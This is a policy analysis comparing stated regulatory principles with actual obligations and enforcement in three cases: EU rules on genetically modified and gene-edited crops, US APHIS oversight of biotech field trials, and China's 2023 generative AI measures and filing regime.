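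EU farmers planted few genetically modified crops in 2006. Oliva and Zarrilli report that Spain had 60,000 hectares of modified maize that year and that five other EU countries had about 8,500 between them. American farmers grew roughly 800 times as many hectares of modified crops as EU farmers did. Romania, not yet a member, had about 100,000 hectares of modified soybeans, more than the six EU countries combined. It had to stop growing them when it joined in January 2007, because the EU had not approved the soybean for cultivation. Romanian farmers could still buy the same kind of bean as imported feed.

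Some countries then banned MON810 as well, including France in 2008 and Germany in 2009, both of which had grown it in 2006. In 2015 the EU made bans simpler by letting governments prohibit the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy, land use or economic effects, without claiming any danger to health or the environment. By that October, 17 countries had used this opt-out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had used it for part of theirs. The Commission also proposed to let countries ban imported genetically modified food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected the idea.

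The EU has continued to import tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soybeans are genetically modified. Most of it is fed to livestock. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on modified feed don't have to be labelled as such, which is somewhat at odds with Byrne's argument that the dispute was about consumer choice.

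A precautionary regulator could justify part of this difference, because a growing crop can cross with its wild relatives or harm insects and ground-up meal cannot. But member states have usually deadlocked over both imports and cultivation, and the Commission has generally approved the imports and left cultivation undecided. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 for planting. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, and in 2013 the General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize but fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, and the Commission still did not approve it.

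Economic dependence is probably the better explanation. European livestock farmers would have found it very hard to replace imported soybeans, but few farmers in Europe needed modified seed. A company that knew only the principle, or that the 100-risk study had found Europe stricter on genetic engineering, would have missed the distinction between imports and cultivation, which mattered most to its sales.

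### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

The 2001 directive exempts plants produced by older methods of mutagenesis (deliberately causing mutations). Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to create large numbers of random mutations, then kept the plants they liked. Newer gene-editing tools, above all CRISPR, described in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen place without leaving DNA from another species in the plant. Seed companies hoped that the exemption would also cover plants edited this way.

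A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that the exemption did not cover newer methods. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed. It ruled that the exemption was meant for techniques with a long safety record, so it did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. The judges reasoned that a wider exemption would fail to respect the precautionary principle.

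Here the stated principle had an independent effect. The directive's wording was ambiguous, and the court used the principle to interpret it as requiring prior approval. No government had to campaign for this result. As with the burden of proof, precaution affected obligations because legislators had put it in a legal text that judges could apply.

The result was scientifically odd, since a plant with a single targeted change needed full approval while one with thousands of random mutations needed none. It was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant has the same DNA sequence as one that arose naturally, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so inspectors could only check the seller's paperwork. The expected sanction for an importer who did not declare the edit could therefore be close to zero, even if the law set a severe penalty.

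### The 2026 regulation

In 2021 the Commission concluded in a study that the existing law was not fit for regulating many gene-edited plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) followed on 17 June. It covers plants that breeders have edited at chosen places in the DNA or given genes from plants they could have been crossed with. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules.

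The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. A Category 1 plant could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit at a chosen place can insert or substitute at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, but can delete any number. Any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein can have at most three such changes. The total limit is 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so a plant with two copies could have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120. A plant designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in Category 1, however small the change. All covered plants that are not in Category 1 are in Category 2.

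| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a field trial or sale | Official confirmation that the plant meets the criteria | Approval based on a risk assessment |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | Genetically modified |
| Label on food | None for gene editing | Genetically modified |
| Monitoring plan for environmental effects | None | Required unless the applicant justifies an exemption |
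| National opt-out from cultivation | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Breeders still bear the burden of proof in Category 1, but they only have to show that the plant meets the criteria, which is much easier than showing that it is safe. The regulation states that checking the criteria involves no risk assessment. For a product going straight to market, EFSA has 30 working days to give its view and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. The total is about 12 weeks, roughly half the time that EFSA alone normally gets for a Category 2 food crop. Member states only advise on the Commission's decision, so they can no longer block a plant by failing to agree.

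Category 2 plants still need approval, but applicants have lighter obligations here too. EFSA can ask for less data where the risks look small, and an approval normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. Applicants can get an EFSA opinion in four months instead of six for plants with useful traits such as drought tolerance.

The European Commission says that the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited crops need the same approval as any other genetically modified crop.

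### Precaution in the text, lighter duties in practice

The language of precaution grew stronger during the negotiations, although the obligations weakened. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024) sets the Commission's proposal beside Parliament's amendments. Parliament added the precautionary principle to the first article, where the Commission had not mentioned it. The final version promises a high level of protection "in accordance with the precautionary principle", while "enhancing innovation, sustainability and competitiveness".

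Invoking the precautionary principle did little to settle the rules on monitoring. The Commission had wanted to drop the monitoring plan for Category 2 plants that were unlikely to pose risks. Parliament replied that "in view of the precautionary principle" every plant should have a plan when it was first approved. The final regulation kept Parliament's phrase but not the universal requirement, and lets authorities waive the plan from the start if the applicant gives good reasons.

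The European Parliament had more success with the national opt-out. The Commission wanted to abolish it for Category 2, arguing that the opt-out would discourage cultivation. Parliament struck out that argument, and the opt-out remains. Parliament had also been divided over the whole package, which it passed at first reading in April 2024 by 336 votes to 238.

The symbolic account fits these changes quite well, since the added words mostly left the lighter duties as they were. The new wording could still matter in court, because the judges relied on such wording in 2018 and might do so again if someone disputes what counts as a Category 1 plant. But the Category 1 criteria are numerical, so they leave judges much less to interpret than the old exemption did.

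### Too strict or too lax?

Critics of the EU's record think it gave up useful crops without any gain in safety. They can cite Byrne's admission that the moratorium was not about public health, and the Commission's 2021 finding that the law did not encourage beneficial products. After the final vote, Parliament's lead negotiator said Parliament had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The farm lobby Copa-Cogeca called the decision a landmark. Some scientists wanted the reform to go further. Its limitations, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), include the excluded traits, the ban in organic farming, and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

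Defenders of the older approach answer that Europeans were entitled to choose a stricter level of protection than Americans. In 2006 the Commission complained that the United States wanted any crop it considered safe to be treated as safe everywhere. The WTO panel did not dispute the EU's right to assess crops for itself, and many consumers did want labels. This is a good defence of strict approval rules but not of the moratorium, because governments that thought a crop too risky could have rejected it and given their reasons.

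Opponents of the 2026 regulation think the EU has become too lax. *EU Parliament disregards science by endorsing deregulation of new GM plants* (2024), a statement issued after Parliament's first vote, argued that lawmakers were putting people and the environment at risk. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said the final vote "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

Their safety argument has some force, because the Category 1 limits restrict the size and number of genetic changes, not their effects. A short edit could still raise the level of a natural toxin. The regulation's supporters can reply that conventional breeding could do the same without prior approval, and that food with a significantly changed composition still needs a separate safety assessment under the EU's novel food rules. That is a strong argument for treating Category 1 plants and conventionally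 bred plants alike, though it doesn't show that either kind is always safe.

The critics have a stronger case on consumer choice. Laboratories often cannot identify an edited plant, so shoppers could avoid one only if sellers passed the information along. The regulation requires a label on the seed but not on the food. In 1999, five governments refused to approve any more modified crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them.

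## Genetically modified crops in the United States

In 1986, while modified crops were still experimental, the American government announced that existing laws were enough to regulate them and that a product's risks mattered more than the technique used to make it. Those principles suggest light obligations, which is roughly what crops already on the market faced. For outdoor trials, however, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) soon required permission for most modified plants, usually because of how the company had made them. European governments stopped approving new crops in 1998, but they had announced that they would be strict.

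### The Coordinated Framework

President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. In the announcement (Reagan Library, 1986), the White House called the United States the world leader in biotechnology, which it expected to become a major industry. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, existing statutes gave agencies authority over research and products. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* explains that officials saw no need for new laws because they assumed genetic engineering itself posed no unique risks.

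The framework splits responsibility for crops among three agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) sets out:

- USDA protects plant health, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including crops that produce their own insecticide.
- The Food and Drug Administration oversees food and animal feed, and runs a voluntary consultation for foods from modified plants.

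An insect-resistant corn can fall under all three, each of which imposes its own duties. In 2003 the seed company Pioneer paid the EPA $72,000 for failing to report promptly that experimental corn in Hawaii had contaminated neighbouring plants, as Agres reported in *GM crop controls questioned*. APHIS investigated what was apparently the same incident and found that Pioneer had not broken any of its permit conditions.

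APHIS relied on existing statutes against plant pests, such as insects and diseases, so in 1987 it began to require permission for a modified plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. This covered most modified plants at the time, because the main technique used genetic material from plant pests.

Douglas Grant, who directs APHIS's inspections of modified crops, says in *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates* (Grant, 2026) that regulation depends on whether a product contains plant-pest sequences and "not on technique used". He is literally right, but the technique often determines whether those sequences are there. Suppose two companies give the same corn the same gene. The first inserts it with a bacterium that causes plant disease, leaving some of the bacterium's DNA behind, so it needs permission for a field trial. The second shoots the gene in on tiny metal particles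 and uses no DNA from a pest. It doesn't need permission unless APHIS has some other reason to think that the corn is a pest.

### Permits, notifications and petitions

APHIS at first required a permit for every trial of a plant it regulated. In 1993 it added a faster route, called notification, for plants it considered low-risk.

| | Notification | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that meet six criteria, such as not being a weed and not producing a drug | All other regulated plants |
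| What the applicant provides | A promise to meet general performance standards | Details of the plant and of how the applicant will contain it |
| Time APHIS has to decide on a trial | 30 days | 120 days |
| Valid for | One year | Up to three years |
| Inspections | A random sample | At least one a year in each state with a trial, and up to seven in total for drug-producing plants |

After its trials, a company can petition APHIS to stop regulating the plant. APHIS compares the plant with the unmodified variety and must grant the petition if it finds no greater plant-pest risk. APHIS then has no authority to keep regulating the plant, so it cannot demand a monitoring plan like those the EU attaches to approvals. The most important American duties therefore apply before a crop reaches the market, and enforcing them means checking experimental fields.

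### The 2005 audit

By 2005 APHIS had approved more than 10,600 applications for trials at over 49,300 sites. Auditors from the USDA Office of Inspector General visited 91 sites in 22 states and reported in *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005) that APHIS lacked basic information about the trials it had approved.

APHIS sometimes knew only the state and county where a trial was located, and it did not always ask afterwards whether the company had planted anything. The vast majority of authorisations were notifications. For these, APHIS did not review applicants' plans for containing their crops, and it let them describe the plans orally if an inspector visited.

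APHIS also knew little about how trials ended. Companies did not have to report what they did with harvests of crops modified to produce drugs or industrial compounds. The auditors found two large harvests of drug-producing crops that had been in storage for over a year without APHIS's knowledge. Some companies left harvested crops in the field for months, where animals could reach the seeds. At one site, passers-by could pick an edible crop that had not been through food safety review.

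APHIS publicly said it would inspect every trial of a drug-producing or industrial crop five times during the growing season and twice in the following year. It failed to do so in 2003, and at one site it missed a violation because nobody did the follow-up inspections. Because APHIS had promised a specific number of inspections, this is a clear test of a stated enforcement policy.

The auditors also found 11 violations missing from APHIS's database, although companies had reported them or APHIS had the information to identify them. APHIS had acted on one of the 11.

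APHIS accepted most of the criticism and had completed or begun 23 of the 28 recommended changes. It agreed to collect the coordinates of planted sites and reports on the disposal of drug-producing and industrial crops. But it refused to collect containment plans from notification applicants, arguing that its performance standards already protected American agriculture. The auditors replied that APHIS was giving up its responsibility "in favor of self-certification".

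Their argument was stronger. A performance standard tells a company what result to achieve and leaves the method open. This is often sensible, but someone has to check the result, and APHIS could not do so when it could not locate the field.

### What was still undone in 2015

The USDA Office of Inspector General returned ten years later and visited 27 sites in six states. APHIS had carried out 25 of the 28 recommendations. The remaining three were to consolidate its rules on accidental releases, regulate the movement of modified seeds, and add its newer powers over noxious weeds to its rules on modified crops. All three required new regulations. APHIS had proposed some in 2008 and received more than 5,500 responses with over 88,000 signatures, but never finalized them.

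Some of the changes APHIS had made did not work. The auditors again found inadequate controls over the location of trials and an incomplete compliance database. APHIS also did not consider a company's past violations when it decided on a new application. This matters because APHIS rarely imposes large fines, so refusing or delaying the next permit could be its strongest sanction.

### What violators paid

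APHIS's *Noncompliance History* lists major incidents since 1995. The largest penalty listed is $500,000, which the lawn-care company Scotts agreed to pay in 2007. That was the usual legal maximum for all the violations in one proceeding. Scotts had been testing a creeping bentgrass that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. APHIS alleged that the company had failed to meet the standards for trials in 19 states between 1999 and 2005 and had let the grass persist in the wild in Oregon.

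| Company | Year settled | Main allegation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotts | 2007 | Failures at grass trials in 19 states | $500,000 |
| Monsanto | 2015 | Failing to keep modified soybeans inside trial sites | $81,200 |
| Monsanto | 2010 | Harvesting experimental cotton with ordinary cotton | $18,690 |
| Syngenta | 2008 | Losing control of 29 pounds of corn seed and reporting it late | $13,125 |

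Scotts' parent company had sales of nearly $3 billion in 2007, so the maximum penalty was less than 0.02% of a year's revenue, compared with 9% for Facebook's FTC penalty. Scotts also had to hold three public workshops and track down the escaped grass, which may well have cost it more than the penalty.

Syngenta's penalty is less surprising than it looks next to Scotts', because it concerned a small amount of seed from a line that APHIS stopped regulating three months after the incident. APHIS gives no amount for several other penalties, including a 2005 penalty against Syngenta for distributing an unapproved corn called Bt10. But penalties were generally low. The University of Hawaii, for example, paid $500 for letting 15 modified papaya trees grow in violation of its permit conditions.

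### ProdiGene, StarLink and Bayer's rice

In 2002 APHIS inspectors found corn sprouting in a soybean field where the biotechnology company ProdiGene had grown a drug-producing variety the year before. They told the company to remove the corn, but the soybeans were harvested with it still standing, and a grain elevator mixed them with 500,000 bushels of other soybeans. USDA held the whole lot at the elevator and destroyed it. ProdiGene had to reimburse the department, pay a $250,000 penalty for this and a second incident, and set up a $1 million trust fund as proof that it could pay for future damage.

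APHIS tightened its rules in August 2003, when it stopped accepting notifications for trials of plants that produce industrial compounds and required a permit for each one. *Introductions of Plants Genetically Engineered To Produce Industrial Compounds* (APHIS, 2005) attributes the change to the agency's lack of experience with the new traits companies were testing, although the timing suggests a response to ProdiGene.

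After the penalty, APHIS inspectors found similar failures at ProdiGene's 2004 trial, where workers had also baled oats from the buffer zone for animal feed. In 2007 the company agreed never to apply for another permit, a far heavier sanction than a fine for a company whose business depends on testing crops.

StarLink corn produced its own insecticide. The EPA approved it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out that the insecticidal protein caused allergies. In 2000 environmental groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink in them. Food companies recalled roughly 300 products, and the developer, Aventis, gave up its registration. The EPA later said it would no longer approve a crop for feed alone. Government scientists tested people who thought they had reacted to the corn and found no evidence of an allergy to the protein. Farmers whose markets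 had suffered still won a $110 million settlement.

The gap between public and private sanctions was even wider for Bayer. In August 2006 the company reported that one of its experimental rice lines had contaminated commercial long-grain rice. APHIS stopped regulating the line that November. It could not establish how the contamination happened, and took no enforcement action. Importers, including the EU, restricted American rice, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. A company estimating its expected sanction from APHIS's record alone would have missed nearly all of the cost.

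These settlements fit the American principle quite well, since permissionless innovation relies heavily on courts and general law. But private liability is an unreliable way to ensure safety. The farmers sued over lost sales, and those losses depended partly on how foreign buyers reacted. If an escaped plant damaged a wild habitat without hurting anybody's sales, there might be no lawsuit.

### The 2020 rule

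In a 2017 proposal, APHIS described its own approach as "regulate first before analyzing risks", and it quoted that phrase when it replaced the old rules (APHIS 2020). Under the new rule, APHIS looked at a plant's trait and how the trait worked, which was much closer to the 1986 principle. The rule's main exemptions covered plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and combinations of plant and trait that APHIS had already reviewed and cleared.

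Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, and written confirmation from APHIS was optional. The EU's 2026 regulation relies on a similar comparison with conventional breeding but requires an official to confirm the result. By late 2024, American developers had at least 99 plants exempted.

The Congressional Research Service reports mixed reactions to the rule. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most modified and gene-edited plants would "escape any oversight". Corn growers welcomed the change. The grain and feed trade, which would have to deal with any unapproved variety in a shipment, thought the rule was too broad and too opaque.

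Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California set the whole rule aside after finding two serious errors (*Nat'l Family Farm Coal. v. Vilsack*, Donato, 2024).

The first concerned noxious weeds, plants that can damage crops, the environment or public health. Congress had widened the department's power over them in 2000. APHIS proposed using that power for modified plants in 2008 and 2017, and in 2017 it wrote that looking only at plant-pest risk was not enough to identify all the dangers. In its 2020 rule, APHIS dropped the idea without addressing those concerns. The judge held that APHIS was not legally required to use the power but had to explain why it had changed its mind.

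The second error concerned conventional breeding. APHIS reasoned that conventionally bred plants had not raised plant-pest concerns, so modified plants that breeders could also have produced conventionally needed no special rules. It relied on a 1989 study without mentioning its conflict with a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, which had found no scientific justification for assuming that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks.

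The judge rejected several other objections. He held, for example, that APHIS could stop requiring data from field trials, because it had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed, based on 30 years of reviewing petitions. APHIS could therefore probably restore much of the rule if it gave better reasons, although the judge doubted that it would adopt the same rule again.

Two industry associations warned that annulling the rule would harm farmers, consumers and developers, but gave the court no evidence. The judge's decision did not affect plants that companies had already introduced under the rule.

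### The position in 2026

The old rules are back in force, so whether a plant is regulated again depends on whether it contains material from a plant pest. Grant says that most gene-edited products fall outside the old rules too, so the groups that sued may have gained less than they hoped. Developers can ask APHIS whether it regulates a particular product. Between restarting this process and mid-September 2025, APHIS answered 65 inquiries, 50 of them about gene-edited products.

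APHIS wants to lighten the rules again. In May 2026 the USDA asked for ideas on future regulation (National Law Review, 2026, *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation as Agricultural Biologicals Policy Continues*). In June APHIS sent the White House an interim rule that would, among other things, exempt plants the EPA already regulates (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*). In November APHIS was still handling petitions one at a time, and asked for comments on Pioneer's petition for an insect-resistant corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

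Party politics explains little of this. The 2017 proposal, published on the last full day of the Obama administration, would also have exempted plants that conventional breeding could produce. The Trump administration issued the 2020 rule, and the Biden administration defended it in court. Trump and Biden both ordered agencies to modernise biotechnology regulation.

APHIS now watches trials more closely than the 2005 audit would suggest. APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) reports 505 inspections in fiscal year 2025, when companies planted at 848 locations. That is about six inspections for every ten locations, although inspectors may have visited some more than once. They found no violation in 91% of inspections. APHIS sent 128 notices of non-compliance, 83 of them prompted by companies' own reports or by checks of records. Late or missing reports, already frequent in 2005, were the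 most common problem. In 11 cases, companies planted in places that APHIS had not authorised.

Notices rarely lead to large fines. The latest civil penalty on APHIS's list of major incidents, which was last updated in November 2025, is Monsanto's from September 2015. APHIS's biotechnology staff has shrunk by 23%, to 62 people.

### Low harm, or little knowledge?

The industry's best defence of light enforcement is that little went wrong. APHIS reports no adverse effects from any of the incidents on its list. The auditors saw relatively few violations during their 2005 visits, and StarLink, the most notorious case, caused no confirmed allergic reactions. If most violations are late paperwork or a few stray plants, small penalties are proportionate, and larger ones might discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. APHIS learned of several cases on the list, including Bayer's, from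 the companies involved.

The auditors concluded that APHIS could not know how much had gone wrong. An agency that cannot locate all the trials will not see everything that escapes from them, so the lack of reported adverse effects does not show that there were none. A later discovery supports the auditors' conclusion. In July 2014 APHIS learned of suspected modified wheat growing at a Montana research centre, and tests confirmed it. Monsanto and university researchers had grown such wheat there between 2000 and 2003, so the plants had gone unreported for about 11 years after the trials ended. APHIS sent both organisations warning letters.

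The auditors showed that APHIS's records could not support its confidence, but they did not show that serious harm had occurred. Doctors would probably have noticed a large health effect from an escaped food crop by now, even if APHIS had not. Slow ecological damage would be much easier to miss. The commercial damage is certain, but APHIS's claim about adverse effects evidently excludes it, since the list includes Bayer's rice.

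## Generative AI in China

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other content on request. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published strict draft rules for these systems. Three months later, the CAC and six other agencies issued a final version with lighter duties and a stated principle of inclusive prudence. The principle and lighter duties appeared together more clearly here than in any of the earlier cases. But officials also began to test public chatbots before they went online, whereas American crop developers could for several years decide for themselves that a plant was exempt.

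### What changed between April and July 2023

A comparison of two English translations shows the changes from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) to the final text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
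|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and serving the public | Serving the public in mainland China |
| Training data | The company must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The company must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | The company must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
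| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, with no stated timing |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, in serious cases that no other law covers | None of its own |
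| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Inclusive prudence | Not mentioned | Article 3 |

The change on training data was probably the most valuable to developers. A large model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it was true. Under the final rules, a company has to show only that it made a proper effort. Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a move from strict compliance towards a negligence standard.

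Under the narrower scope, companies, universities and other bodies can develop and use generative AI without following these rules, as long as they don't offer it to the public in mainland China.

Deleting the fine made less difference. The maximum was only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) points out that regulators can still impose financial penalties under other laws. The laws named in the final text include the Personal Information Protection Law, which the CAC partly relied on when it fined Didi 8 billion yuan.

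A few duties became heavier. Companies now have to report illegal content to the authorities. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also think inspectors can demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft asked for descriptions of them.

Article 3 of the final text includes inclusive prudence, along with a promise to regulate services by category and grade. AGORA translates the term as "tolerant and cautious", but the Chinese term is the same one that Premier Li promoted in 2017. Article 3 of the draft supported innovation but did not use the term.

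The principle and the lighter duties came in the same revision, so the principle is unlikely to have caused the lighter duties. Sun and Zeng attribute many of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning also signed the final text, whereas the CAC had issued the draft alone. China's economy was slumping, and the government wanted to restore investors' confidence. This fits well with the common cause account, in which the same pressures led to both the principle and the lighter duties.

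### How a public chatbot gets online

Lawyers disagreed about the new rule on security assessments. Slaughter and May called it a tightening, while Sun and Zeng thought it avoided a blanket requirement. Sun and Zeng are right about the text, which is narrower than the draft that covered every public service. But officials apply the rule to nearly all chatbots and image generators open to the public.

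Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes the procedure. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A typical application has five steps:

1. The company files its algorithm with the CAC, which is largely a formality. When the CAC introduced this kind of filing for recommendation algorithms in 2022, companies had until ten working days after launch to complete it.
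2. If the product is for the public, the company makes a second filing for the model through the provincial cyberspace office. It submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company gives officials test accounts. They, or possibly outside testers, try out the model before it launches.
4. If the results don't satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
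5. The CAC publishes the successful filing. The service then has to display the model's name and filing number.

Lawyers at Fangda Partners still described a "dual filing" requirement two years later (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). An app that merely calls a model already on file only has to register with the local office.

A national standard in force since November 2025 supports the assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that a company must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed types of risk. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, so filters should remove some of the bad answers before users see them. The model must also answer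 ordinary questions, so a company can't pass simply by making it refuse everything difficult.

Observers disagree about whether this amounts to prior approval. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy quoted by Bit Wise, says officials treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. A draft of Angela Zhang's article calls the assessment a licensing requirement, but a passage of hers quoted by Bit Wise cites lawyers who saw many firms merely registering.

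Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. The sources agreed that officials test models before launch and can keep them offline, but contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices run the tests themselves. The interviews are also few and now more than two years old.

A company cannot formally fail, because it can always revise the model and try again. The result can be a long delay instead of a refusal, as with the EU's moratorium on genetically modified crops.

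The final text doesn't state any of this explicitly, and it dropped the draft's requirement to submit the assessment before launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal lawmaking might follow. Public chatbots therefore stay offline by default until officials are satisfied, but this default comes mainly from how the CAC uses its filing system. Anyone using the binding default account, and so looking for such rules in legislation, would have missed this one in 2023.

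### More than a thousand filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) count of generative AI services has grown quickly. The figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the CAC's latest announcement of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

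| Date | Services filed in total | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

By the end of October 2026, another 955 apps or functions had registered because they use a model already on file.

In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised "inclusive and prudent" governance, a better filing process and lower compliance costs. The faster pace since then is consistent with his promise, but it could also be because more companies applied. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants are stuck or how long they wait. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process. That isn't a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic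 institutions, which may never have wanted to release them.

### Support for industry or protection for the public?

Angela Zhang argues that the 2023 rules matter mainly as a signal. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for hints about how to use it. A law is a more credible hint than a speech because several departments have to agree on the text. The final version left out many of the CAC's toughest proposals, so investors and officials could infer that the supporters of AI development had won the argument inside the government.

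She also thinks the rules offer the public little protection, because they mostly restate existing law and leave the hard questions unanswered. For example, they forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when training a model but don't define what counts as infringement. The government has little reason to be strict, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and American restrictions on chip exports have made it more anxious to keep up. She therefore expected regulators to be strict about content but lenient towards large AI firms on most other matters. She warns that lenient regulators may fall behind the technology until it causes accidents or even disasters, which is a version of delayed reversal.

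The drafting history supports her claim about the signal, but it is less certain how much the signal restrains officials. She expects the language about tolerance to discourage agencies and courts from being strict, but inclusive prudence was already in national law when regulators fined Alibaba and Didi. She also concedes that rules labelled "interim" are a weak commitment.

Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), a commentary for the state newspaper China Daily, presents the same rules as quick responses to concrete harms. Regulators first addressed recommendation algorithms, in rules that took effect in March 2022, and then "deep synthesis", the technology behind realistic fake images, audio and video. The generative AI rules followed in 2023. Zhang argues that narrow rules that officials can revise protect people sooner than one large law would.

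The newest rules in this series concern AI companions, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and give vulnerable groups extra protection. Zhang Linghan cites emotional dependence and social isolation, especially among children and the elderly, as reasons for the rules.

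In 2025, the government also tightened the duty to label AI-generated content by issuing separate labelling measures and supporting national standards. Both versions of the 2023 rules had already required labels on images and video by referring to the deep synthesis rules.

These later duties weaken Angela Zhang's claim that the public gets little protection, which she made before they existed. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, so the claim that China acted quickly is also well founded. But Zhang Linghan gives no figures on harm or enforcement, and quick rules don't protect people if companies can ignore them. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, such as those on personal data and copyright, while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

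The two scholars disagree less than it first seems. Zhang Linghan, a listed drafter of the standard, wrote in 2023 that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security, and Angela Zhang quotes the remark to support her own argument. Both accounts can be true if officials are generally lenient with companies but act quickly on harms the public can see.

### From app removals to the 2026 campaign

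The first enforcement came before the rules took effect. By February 2023, Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Around the beginning of August, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store. Angela Zhang, citing press reports, says Apple acted on official orders.

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on the first phase, lists targets including companies that had not filed or registered their models, platforms with weak security and content review, missing labels, and "data poisoning" (planting misleading material for AI systems to absorb). The CAC also opened an online section where the public could report problems with AI.

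By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. They had removed over 6 million pieces of content, dealt with more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down nine open-source datasets.

The 14,000 products are more than six times the roughly 2,200 services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. The total covers every kind of violation, not just failure to file, but it suggests that many AI products were operating outside the system and that the CAC had tolerated some of them for a long time. In 2023, regulators had promised platform companies steady supervision instead of campaigns, but the CAC evidently still found a campaign useful for AI.

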